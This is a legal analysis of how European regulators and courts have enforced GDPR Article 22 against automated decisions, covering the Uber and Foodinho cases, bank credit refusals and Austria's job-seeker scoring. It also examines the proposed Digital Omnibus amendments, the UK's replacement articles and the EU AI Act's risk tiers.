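All four drivers went through what Uber described as the same procedure, so the outcome depended instead on evidence that somebody had dealt with the individual. Turner (2023) stresses that the court rejected Uber's argument "on the facts", so Uber could fairly say afterwards that the rulings concerned a few British drivers whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. A company with an identical procedure might win if it keeps records of what its reviewers read, whom they called and how often they overruled the software.

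An interview is not perfect evidence either. An employee can listen politely for ten minutes and then confirm what the software had already found. The court did not hold that the interviewed driver had committed fraud, or that the reviewers weighed his answers properly. If the accusation was false, he lost his account just as wrongly as the others, but he could not use Article 22 to challenge it. (How often reviewers really change an outcome is a question for experiments, not for case law.)

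The Amsterdam rulings also help to explain which deactivations the AP chose to punish. For suspected fraud, the AP's finding covers temporary suspensions. Uber says people reviewed the permanent deactivations, but the Court of Appeal had found this kind of review symbolic in three cases. To fine Uber for permanent fraud deactivations in general, the AP would have had to show that the review was usually symbolic. It could avoid that dispute by relying on suspensions that, according to its findings, nobody had reviewed.

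### Prices, ratings and assigned rides

The other two judgments were about access to information, but the Court of Appeal had to decide which processes were automated decisions before it could say what the companies had to explain. According to Biber, the court found that these included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating drivers for suspected fraud.

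Nobody doubts that software alone matches passengers with drivers, since no employee could do it in the few seconds available. The significance condition is harder to meet, because one badly paid ride does not significantly affect a driver. The court therefore looked at Uber's pricing as a whole. The system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so it produces a succession of decisions that together determine what he can earn. This reasoning is also an answer to the problem of trivial refusals that the Austrian Supreme Court has put to the CJEU in the Universal Versand case, although adding up decisions is more natural for a driver who depends on one platform than for a customer who shops in many places.

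In 2021 the District Court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* by the drivers' union ADCU. The judgment required Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe it as the first in which a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal court also required Ola to give meaningful information about its fraud probability scores and the earnings profiles it used when allocating work.

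Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory. The court required the companies to name the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. It also rejected their appeal to trade secrets, because they could disclose part of the information and withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate. But it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and that the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation. He points to the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated. On the Dutch court's reading, the interviewed driver had no right to an explanation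 because the decision about him was not fully automated, which is also why he lost his case under Article 22.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling entitling two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, to explanations. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The initial sum corresponds to 146 days of non-compliance at that rate. The judge called the failure "serious", according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

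### Food couriers in Italy

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted against food-delivery companies before the AP acted against Uber. In the summer of 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish company Glovo, €2.6 million, and Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million. Foodinho had about 19,000 couriers and Deliveroo's subsidiary about 8,000.

Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score", based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants. Couriers with higher scores could book working hours first, so the good hours were gone by the time those with low scores could book. The Garante treated this as automated decision-making with a significant effect on the courier, even though no single calculation resulted in a dismissal. It found that Foodinho had not explained the system properly or ensured that its results were accurate and fair, and had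 given couriers no effective way to reach a person, state their view and contest the result. The Garante ordered Foodinho to correct these failings. The findings against Deliveroo, about how its software allocated orders and hours, were similar.

The AP fined Uber for letting software decide at all, whereas the Garante's findings under Article 22 concerned missing safeguards, so a company could in principle have kept its scoring system and added a real way to reach a human.

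In October 2022 a 26-year-old Foodinho courier died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. The company's system then sent an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaching the terms of his contract. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation on its own initiative. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It found, among other things, that the company used automated decisions to deactivate or block accounts without adequate safeguards, and it ordered the company to have people review such decisions and to change the messages. A reviewer who had opened the dead courier's file would presumably have stopped the message to him.

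All of the Italian fines also covered breaches that have little to do with automated decisions, such as keeping data for too long, so they do not show how large a fine the Garante would consider appropriate for an infringement of Article 22 alone.

### Credit cards in Berlin and Hamburg

The two German fines for automated credit decisions are very similar. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000. A customer had applied for a credit card through an online form, and the bank's program refused him although he had a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him general information about its scoring procedure and nothing about his own case. He could not tell why he had been refused, so he could not contest the decision.

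In September 2025 the Hamburg authority announced that it had fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, and had not answered properly when they asked why.

In both cases the company's silence was decisive, and neither authority fined the company simply for letting a program refuse applications. The applicants' good finances mattered mainly because they helped bring the cases to light. A well-paid customer with a good score who is refused a credit card asks why, while someone with heavy debts will usually guess the reason and not ask. Someone with an unremarkable record whom the program refused by mistake is also less likely to complain, so authorities that depend on complaints will tend to miss her case.

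German courts now also review orders to stop a practice. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld one against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes. These people have not applied for a loan and may not know that the company has assessed them.

### Job-seekers in Austria

The longest dispute about a public body concerns the Austrian employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), which planned to use a program that estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education and previous employment. The program sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances, and the AMS intended to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. A counsellor would see the result and could change it.

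In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the program from January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis. The authority doubted that counsellors' right to depart from the program's result would mean much in practice. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 did not apply because counsellors made the final decision and the AMS had instructed them not to adopt the program's result unthinkingly.

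The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled this judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU decided the SCHUFA case. It applied the CJEU's reasoning to an organisation that uses its own score. If counsellors draw strongly on the estimate when they decide what support someone receives, the estimate may itself be the automated decision, even if a counsellor has the final say. The court annulled the judgment because the lower court had not established how much the estimate would influence counsellors.

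This matters well beyond employment services. A bank that computes scores internally could no longer rely on having an employee sign every refusal if she nearly always follows the score. The Amsterdam court had asked whether Uber's reviewers really did anything in the four drivers' cases. The Austrian court asks how much a score generally influences the people who receive it, which an authority can investigate without reconstructing each file. The two approaches will often lead to the same result, but not always. If a conscientious counsellor reads every file thoroughly and still chooses the same group as the program 98 times out of 100, the Amsterdam judges would probably see real human involvement. Under the Austrian test, much would depend on whether she chose those groups because of the program's output or reached the same conclusions on her own.

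### Judges who did not need Article 22

Some of the best-known rulings against automated systems rest on law other than Article 22 of the GDPR. SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked data from several public bodies and produced "risk reports" on people worth investigating for fraud. Human rights organisations argued, among other things, that a risk report was an automated decision. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague agreed that a report significantly affected the person's private life, although it had no legal effect. Biber explains that the court then left open whether Article 22 applied, because it had another ground for ruling against SyRI. It found that the legislation behind the system gave too little information about how it worked, and so violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

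That route involves more weighing than Article 22 because it includes the proportionality test. It also covered risk reports, which Article 22 might not have. The reports were only suggestions about whom to investigate, so the government could have argued that officials made every decision that followed.

Italian administrative courts took another approach after an algorithm that the education ministry used to place teachers in schools assigned thousands of them to the wrong posts. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the ministry had to make the rules inside the program fully knowable to citizens and judges. In September the administrative court for Lazio went further, saying that software may only assist an official and that even a perfectly accurate program could not replace the official's judgement. This rule is stricter than Article 22, which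 allows exceptions, and close to the French commission's objection of 1975. But the court derived it from the Italian constitution and principles of fair procedure, so it binds only public bodies and would not have helped a courier or a driver.

### How many decisions, and how long did they take?

PPC Land describes Article 22 as a provision that authorities now actively enforce. The timing partly supports this, since several of the most important decisions date from 2025 and 2026, but the size of the fines is a reason for caution. The three Italian and two German fines total about €10.9 million, and the Uber fine is roughly 76 times that total. If Uber wins its appeal, the fines under Article 22 over eight years will look very modest for a rule that applies to lenders, employers, insurers and public bodies across the EU.

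Enforcement in the Netherlands is similarly uneven. PPC Land, citing European Data Protection Board figures, reports that 0.03% of Dutch cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Yet the Uber fine alone equals about 72% of all GDPR fines that authorities in the European Economic Area imposed in 2025. A company deciding whether to automate thus faces a very small chance of a fine, but that fine may be enormous. Managers who have never heard of anyone being caught may ignore the risk, even though in economic theory a large enough fine can offset its low probability.

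The French drivers complained in 2020, and the AP took six years to decide, issuing its decision four years after the last suspensions it examined. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* dates the start of the AP's investigation into the data transfers to April 2021, so the authority was already working on the same complaint by then. Part of the delay is understandable, because the AP split the complaint into separate cases and had to coordinate with other authorities, but a driver whom the software suspended in 2018 still had no final ruling eight years later.

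Drivers who went to court themselves did somewhat better. The Amsterdam claimants got a first judgment in March 2021 and an appeal judgment two years later, but then had to return to court to make Uber obey it. They also needed the support of a union and a specialised organisation. Few people who lose an account or a credit card have that kind of help. Many also do not know their rights. In a survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware that they could ask for human intervention when a system makes a decision about them.

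Announced fines may also never be paid. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. The investigation may matter more than the fine in ending a practice. Uber had stopped the automated deactivations long before the AP's decision, though it is unknown whether the complaint, the lawsuits or its own review led it to do so.

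### Where proportionality came in

When authorities and courts decided whether a company had infringed Article 22, they did not weigh the benefits of automation against its harms. Nothing in the published accounts of the Uber decision suggests that the AP asked how much fraud the suspensions prevented, or whether employees would have wrongly suspended more drivers than the software did. Uber seems not to have based its public defence on such a comparison either. A bright-line rule excludes this comparison when deciding whether there was an infringement, which made the AP's legal task easier. It also means the decision contains no information about whether drivers were better or worse off with the software.

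The authorities did weigh the circumstances of each case when they set the penalty. The GDPR requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and authorities must consider factors such as the gravity and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected and whether the company acted intentionally. The Berlin authority said it had treated the bank's high turnover and the deliberate design of its application process as aggravating factors, and had reduced the fine because the bank had admitted the infringement and already changed its procedures.

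Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the AP could have fined it up to 4% of that, or roughly €1.78 billion. The €825 million fine was 46% of the maximum. In its decision, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the AP called the matter serious enough to justify the amount. The maximum was based on 2025 turnover even though the conduct ended in 2022, so a company that grows during a slow investigation oddly faces a higher maximum fine.

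Uber's figure of 126 drivers is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to whether Uber infringed Article 22, because suspending even one driver by software alone would infringe it. A court could therefore accept that the AP overestimated the harm and cut the fine sharply, while upholding the AP's whole interpretation of Article 22.

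## When may a fully automated decision be taken anyway?

A company that wants software alone to suspend drivers or refuse loans needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The company, as controller, has to prove that its exception applies. Most of the current argument is about the contract exception, because a company can rely on it without an authorising law or the person's explicit consent.

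### Necessary for a contract

A bank must decide whether the woman who applied online for €5,000 is likely to repay it. On a generous reading of the contract exception, the bank may let either a program or a loan officer decide, because the decision is necessary for the loan contract. On a strict reading, the bank must show that it needs a program to make the decision, which is hard because banks lent money for centuries without one.

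Neither reading works well. Hiring, dismissal, insurance, rent and Uber drivers' accounts all involve contracts, so the generous reading would exempt most of the private decisions that Article 22 covers. Under the strict reading, the exception would almost never apply, because people could take almost any decision if a company employed enough of them.

The European data protection authorities took a middle course in guidelines revised in 2018, which require a controller to show that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and uses software to discard the irrelevant ones because staff cannot feasibly read them all. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU read similar words in another article of the GDPR strictly. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable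 and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. But that case concerned the legal grounds for using personal data at all, so it does not settle what the words mean in Article 22.

The scope of the exception depends heavily on what counts as workable. Suppose the bank gets 3,000 applications a day, and a loan officer can read 16 in a working day, at half an hour each. Reading every file would take almost 190 officers, which the bank can plausibly call unworkable. But if its program refuses 600 applicants, 38 officers could read those files while the program approves the rest. (The European Commission took a similar view of loans in 1992.) On this view, the exception would cover most automatic approvals and far fewer automatic refusals.

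### Explicit consent

A bank that relies on consent has to show that the applicant explicitly agreed to the automated decision, knew what she was agreeing to, and had a real choice. A clause in the general terms and conditions is not enough. A box she has to tick to get any loan is not enough either, unless the bank can explain why her agreement was still free. A bank can show free consent much more easily if applicants who decline the automated check get a loan officer's decision within a few days, on the same terms. If a loan decided by the officer costs two percentage points more, the difference starts to look like a penalty for declining the automated check.

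It is therefore awkward for a bank to rely on both consent and contract. If it offers everybody a human alternative, it shows that the alternative is workable and undermines its claim that automation is necessary, but without one it will struggle to show that consent was free. A bank that offers the alternative may still be able to rely on both grounds if only a few applicants choose the loan officer, since it can then argue that she could not have dealt with all 3,000.

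Consent is weakest where one side depends on the other. A courier who earns his living through one app will agree to almost any terms it presents, and data protection authorities generally doubt that workers can consent freely to what their employer wants. Even where there is no such dependence, people click through consent requests without reading them. If courts accepted those clicks as consent, any company with a web form could exempt itself from the prohibition.

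### A law that authorises the decision

Under the remaining exception, the legislature weighs the competing interests. EU or national law may authorise solely automated decisions if it also lays down suitable measures to protect the people affected. The controller then has to show only that its decision falls within that law and complies with its conditions.

Germany, for example, has used this exception for insurance claims. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) lets an insurer decide a claim automatically when it grants the customer's request. German authorities may also issue fully automated administrative decisions where a law allows it and an official would have no discretion. Both rules cover cases in which a human would probably add little.

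A legislature may not be so selective. It could authorise automated decisions across a whole sector and add a complaints form as the "suitable measure". Courts can check whether the safeguards are adequate, as the CJEU told the Wiesbaden court to do in the SCHUFA case, but only if someone brings a challenge.

### What the person gets in return

If a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The controller needs a channel through which people can reach someone who can change the result, which Foodinho did not have when the Italian authority fined it.

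These safeguards usually operate after the decision, and only for people who ask. If 3% of the 600 applicants the bank refuses each day object, it has to review 18 files a day, which is little more than one loan officer's work. The bank therefore needs only one or two officers if the contract exception covers refusals, instead of 38. This difference explains much of lenders' interest in the exception, and also why a right to human intervention is a poor substitute for the prohibition if most people do not use it.

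Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. They include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A controller may not base a solely automated decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to this use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the controller must have suitable safeguards in place. Contractual necessity is not enough, so a life insurer whose program rejects applicants because of their medical history needs their explicit consent or such a law, even if nobody could price the policy without the data.

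Article 22(4) is hard to apply to data that reveal something sensitive indirectly. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the CJEU held that the name of an official's partner can count as sensitive data because it may reveal the official's sexual orientation. A lender's program that is never given applicants' ethnic origin may still infer much of it from first names and addresses. How far the court's reasoning extends to such statistical proxies is unsettled. If it extends far, Article 22(4) would restrict many ordinary scoring models.

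The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft of GDPR amendments, would let developers keep sensitive data that incidentally ended up in an AI model if removing it would take disproportionate effort and they protect it from further use. But Article 22(4) allows fully automated decisions based on sensitive data only with consent or for substantial public interest, so this exception would not by itself let a bank base an automated refusal on such data.

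### Section 37a in Germany

The SCHUFA judgment cast doubt on section 31 of the BDSG, Germany's old provision on scoring. Its replacement, section 37a, has been in force since 20 November 2026.

The federal government first proposed a section 37a in February 2024, in a bill that lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. That version barred anyone relying on it from calculating a score with special categories of data, the person's name, data from her use of social networks, her address, or payments into and out of her bank accounts. It also excluded scores about minors. Addresses were probably excluded because they let a lender mark someone down for her neighbours' debts, and bank payments because they can reveal a course of therapy or a donation to a political party. The enacted section also lists restrictions, in its second and third paragraphs.

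A list of this kind is a bright-line rule within an exception to another bright-line rule. A credit agency cannot justify using postcodes by showing that they predict defaults well, although that would be a good argument in a risk assessment. Excluding data may make the agency's model less accurate, and some applicants whom the data would have helped will be worse off. For instance, bank statements might have shown that a young woman with no credit history had paid her rent on time for three years.

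Whether such a list matters depends on when it applies. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint resolution that the German data protection authorities adopted on 26 November, reads section 37a narrowly but extends its influence in another way. It treats the section purely as an exception to the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR. The section provides no legal basis for processing personal data, because Article 6 lists those bases exhaustively. Citing the SCHUFA judgment, the authorities add that a national rule would breach EU law if it also set out when processing particular data is lawful.

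On its own, this would leave a large gap. A lender whose employees really decide each application is outside Article 22, so it needs no exception and the lists do not bind it directly. The lists also do not directly bind a lender that decides by machine on the basis of contract or consent, because section 37a leaves those two exceptions untouched, as the Datenschutzkonferenz confirms.

The authorities answer that the lists express a considered judgement by the legislature, and that this judgement also matters in comparable cases. If a controller justifies scoring by its legitimate interests, it has to balance them against the person's interests, and it should include the reasoning behind the lists in that balance, whether or not the score leads to an automated decision. If it relies on a contract or a legal obligation instead, it must consider the lists when it examines whether it needs the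 data.

This is ingenious but somewhat fragile. Germany cannot ban the use of addresses in all scoring, but a lender that uses them will have to explain to a German authority why the legislature's reasons do not apply to it. Under a balancing test, the lender can at least try to win that argument. Courts do not have to follow the resolution, and the CJEU may eventually find that the authorities used interpretation to bring back a rule that EU law prevents Germany from enacting.

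### The Digital Omnibus and the contract exception

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would change Article 22 in two ways, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that sets out when they are permitted. It would also adopt something close to the generous reading of the contract exception, so that a decision could be "necessary" even if a human could have taken it. The AI Omnibus, which is already law, did not change Article 22.

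The first change probably matters less, though it attracted more attention. The Commission's text would still allow such decisions only in the three existing cases, and "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" cover exactly the same decisions. The wording could still have some effect, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may be less strict about the conditions of a permission. The second change would alter results directly, since the bank with 600 refusals a day would no longer have to explain why 38 loan officers could not read them.

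The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. By then the member states' governments were rewriting the proposal in the Council. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the Council's apparent removal of the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22.

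The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note that accompanied the second draft in April, confirms this. In it, the Council's presidency wrote that it had considered the joint opinion further and that several governments had demanded a text that kept "the prohibition with limited exemptions". The May draft kept the Commission's generous reading in the explanatory recital 38, which says that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. The controller therefore compares automated solutions only with each other, not with a decision by the loan officer.

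So the governments restored the form of the prohibition but kept much of the substantive change in a recital, where it has less legal force. How much less is debatable. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticises the Council for moving much of what remained of the Commission's reforms into recitals and guidance, and notes that recitals can influence interpretation but are not binding. The CJEU does not allow a recital to override an article. But "necessary" is vague enough for a recital to shape its meaning without contradicting it, and a bank's lawyers would certainly cite recital 38 for that purpose. In the SCHUFA case, the court relied on Recital 71 when it decided how broad the word "decision" was.

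The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and describes disputes about cookie banners and the use of personal data to train AI. Article 22 was apparently no longer a major point of contention by then. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* listed the three subjects in its title as the main issues still open among governments in June. The October position therefore probably keeps the spring compromise, with the prohibition in the article and the generous reading in the recital.

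The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position and, according to Rudl, should do so in February 2027. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that their joint draft of 25 June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft from the civil liberties committee.

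That draft may not survive. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy, which the campaign group noyb sorted by whether they would weaken or strengthen protection. The *Data Privacy Ranking* on its GDPR-OMNIBUS website lists 248 weakening and 24 strengthening amendments from the European People's Party, the largest group, and 8 weakening and 25 strengthening amendments from the Greens. The classifications are noyb's own and the totals cover all the subjects together, so they indicate the mood in Parliament better than they predict the wording of Article 22. Once Parliament has voted, it will negotiate the final text with the Council.

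### Should the exception be wider?

The Commission justifies its changes on grounds of legal certainty, and the complaint behind them is fair. Under the authorities' guidelines, a lender has to guess whether a regulator will consider 38 extra loan officers a workable alternative, and it could face a large fine if it guesses wrong. Customers also like quick answers, and the prohibition applies to approvals as well as refusals.

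In some ways, a better argument for loosening the exception is that a narrow one can lead companies to disguise automated decisions. A lender that is unsure whether the exception applies can hire an employee to confirm the program's refusals and then claim that its decisions are not solely automated. If the claim succeeds, the applicant loses the safeguards in Article 22(3), even though the employee only signs off on the program's decision. With a wider exception, the lender could admit that the program decides, and would then have to explain the logic and let a person reconsider the case on request. Applicants might well be better off if they use those rights.

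Critics reply that the wider exception would reach far beyond consumer loans. EDRi (2026) objects to turning a prohibition into a permission and to weakening the necessity test. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also opposes the move away from a general ban. Under the generous reading, for example, a platform such as Uber could argue that it has to suspend drivers suspected of fraud to perform its contracts with drivers and passengers, even if a human could have reviewed each case first. It would still have to show that the suspension itself was necessary and provide the safeguards, but the driver would be out of work while waiting for a review.

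Critics also object to the procedure. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that the Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment, and reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute that found the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the subjects on which the Commission invited views beforehand, over four weeks in autumn 2025, and automated decisions are not among them. Nobody therefore seems to have estimated how many more decisions companies would automate, or how many people would ask for a review, although the case for loosening the rules depends heavily on the number of review requests.

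A narrower amendment could address much of the lenders' complaint, though they would still object to paying for the 38 officers. The law could exempt decisions that give the person everything she asked for, as Germany already does for insurance claims, and keep the strict test for refusals, suspensions and dismissals. Customers would get quick approvals, and a company would still have to justify each kind of adverse decision it automated.

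### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and then went further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For most decisions there is no longer a closed list of exceptions. An organisation may take a significant decision by machine alone if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data, and that ground can be its own legitimate interests, which Article 22 does not accept. (The Act excludes one new ground, a list of purposes such as preventing crime for which organisations need no balancing test.)

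In return, the organisation must inform people of the decisions it has taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These are roughly the safeguards of Article 22(3), but in Britain they now provide nearly all the protection.

The old restriction still applies to sensitive data. If a decision rests even partly on such data, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a reason of substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. The British legislature kept a bright line for the data it thought most dangerous and dropped it elsewhere, although a refused loan can do as much damage when the program used only income and postcode.

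British law defines a solely automated decision more clearly than EU law does, as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. A decision should therefore still fall under the rules if an employee merely confirms a score. But the Act lets a minister adjust this protection by specifying in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers also promised during the bill's passage that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, would write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

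In December 2025, six months after the Act became law, the Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Supporters of the Commission's proposal can cite this finding, but it concerned the British system as a whole, so it doesn't show that the new articles protect people as well as Article 22 does. The practical difference appears when nobody complains. If a bank in Belfast refuses 600 applicants a day by machine and gives them the required information and a working appeal, it complies with the new articles even if none of them appeals. A bank in Dublin that does the same still needs an exception for every refusal, and the Irish authority can order it to stop if it has none.

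## How does the EU AI Act sort systems by risk?

The program that the bank in Dublin uses to refuse 600 applicants a day is high-risk under the AI Act because it assesses people's creditworthiness. This classification would apply even if an employee took every decision. Whether a loan officer really reconsiders the refusals therefore doesn't affect it, although that matters a great deal under Article 22 of the GDPR.

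A provider can work out where a system belongs in six steps:

1. Is it an AI system? If not, or if the Act excludes it (as it does military systems), the provider can stop here.
2. Does Article 5 ban the practice? If so, nobody may sell or use the system for it.
3. Is the system high-risk under Article 6, either because of the product it belongs to or because its use appears on the list in Annex III?
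4. If its use is on the list, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply? If not, the provider and the deployer have the Act's main duties.
5. Does Article 50 require transparency? The provider of a chatbot, for example, must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine.
6. If none of this applies, the Act requires nothing specific to the system. Its provider and deployer only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, and they may follow voluntary codes.

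(General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter with separate duties.)

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count three. They leave out limited risk, the level for systems with transparency duties, because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. That seems right, since a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a machine.

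### When a program is not AI

The first step, checking whether a program is an AI system, excludes some programs that refuse people. The definition in Article 3(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page reproduces, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with two rules from its credit department, which refuse anyone who earns less than €1,500 a month or has an unpaid debt. A program that applies these rules infers nothing, and a recital of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

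The refusals are still solely automated decisions under Article 22, which applies to automated processing of any kind. The two rules may well turn away a larger number of reliable borrowers than the scoring program did, so this step sorts systems by technique rather than by how dangerous they are.

### Bans with conditions

Article 5 bans nine practices. Some, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, have little to do with ordinary decisions about customers or workers. Others are closer to such decisions, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime.

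For crime prediction, the word "solely" separates the banned tier from the high-risk tier. Article 5 bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling or on an assessment of someone's personality. Annex III, in the text on Springlex, lists police systems as high-risk if they assess a person's risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. A police force can therefore move its program from the banned tier to the high-risk tier by adding other facts to the profile. Lawyers have argued for years about "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, and they may now argue about it in the AI Act too.

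Several bans also require a risk estimate. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical or safety reasons.

The AI Omnibus added the newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that builds an image generator for other purposes infringes the ban only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Better safeguards can therefore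 take an image generator out of the banned tier, though not a system for prohibited social scoring.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The product route matters mainly for physical safety. According to the European Commission, to qualify under Article 6(1), a system must be a product covered by certain EU product laws or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Software that guides a surgical robot is a typical example.

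The AI Omnibus narrowed this route. A component used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

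AI systems used in decisions about people mostly enter the high-risk tier through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses, for instance, include sorting job applications, allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour, and ending contracts.

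Many disputes about Article 22 would not arise under this list. If Uber's software for rating and deactivating drivers is an AI system, it is on the list whether or not two reviewers in Kraków confirm the result. An AI system that an online shop uses to check creditworthiness before offering payment by instalments is probably covered too, and nobody first has to decide whether being refused instalments on a washing machine significantly affects the customer.

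Because the list is so simple, it ignores differences between systems with the same use. One bank's program may wrongly refuse 1% of its applicants and another's 10%, yet both programs are high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe the tiers as the result of an abstract assessment by the EU legislature and the Commission, which considered kinds of use rather than individual systems.

Like other bright-line rules, the list can also treat similar cases differently. It includes programs that price life insurance but not those that price car insurance, although a young driver who cannot afford car insurance may have to turn down a job. The Commission can add a use only if it poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission saw no immediate need to change the list in its first review,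 published on 22 May 2026.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This exemption exists because the tier would otherwise include much harmless office software. For example, a program that removes duplicate job applications is a recruitment tool, but it has little influence on who gets the job.

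The system has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding those duplicates.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A recital gives the example of a program that checks afterwards whether a teacher departed from her usual grading.
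- It prepares an assessment, for instance by translating documents before an official reads them.

It is not entirely clear whether meeting one of the four conditions is enough. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, writes in *High-risk AI systems* that a system that meets one of them poses no significant risk. But the opening words of Article 6(3), which activeMind.legal reproduces, make the absence of significant risk the general requirement, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A cautious provider will therefore want to show both that its system meets a condition and that it poses no significant risk.

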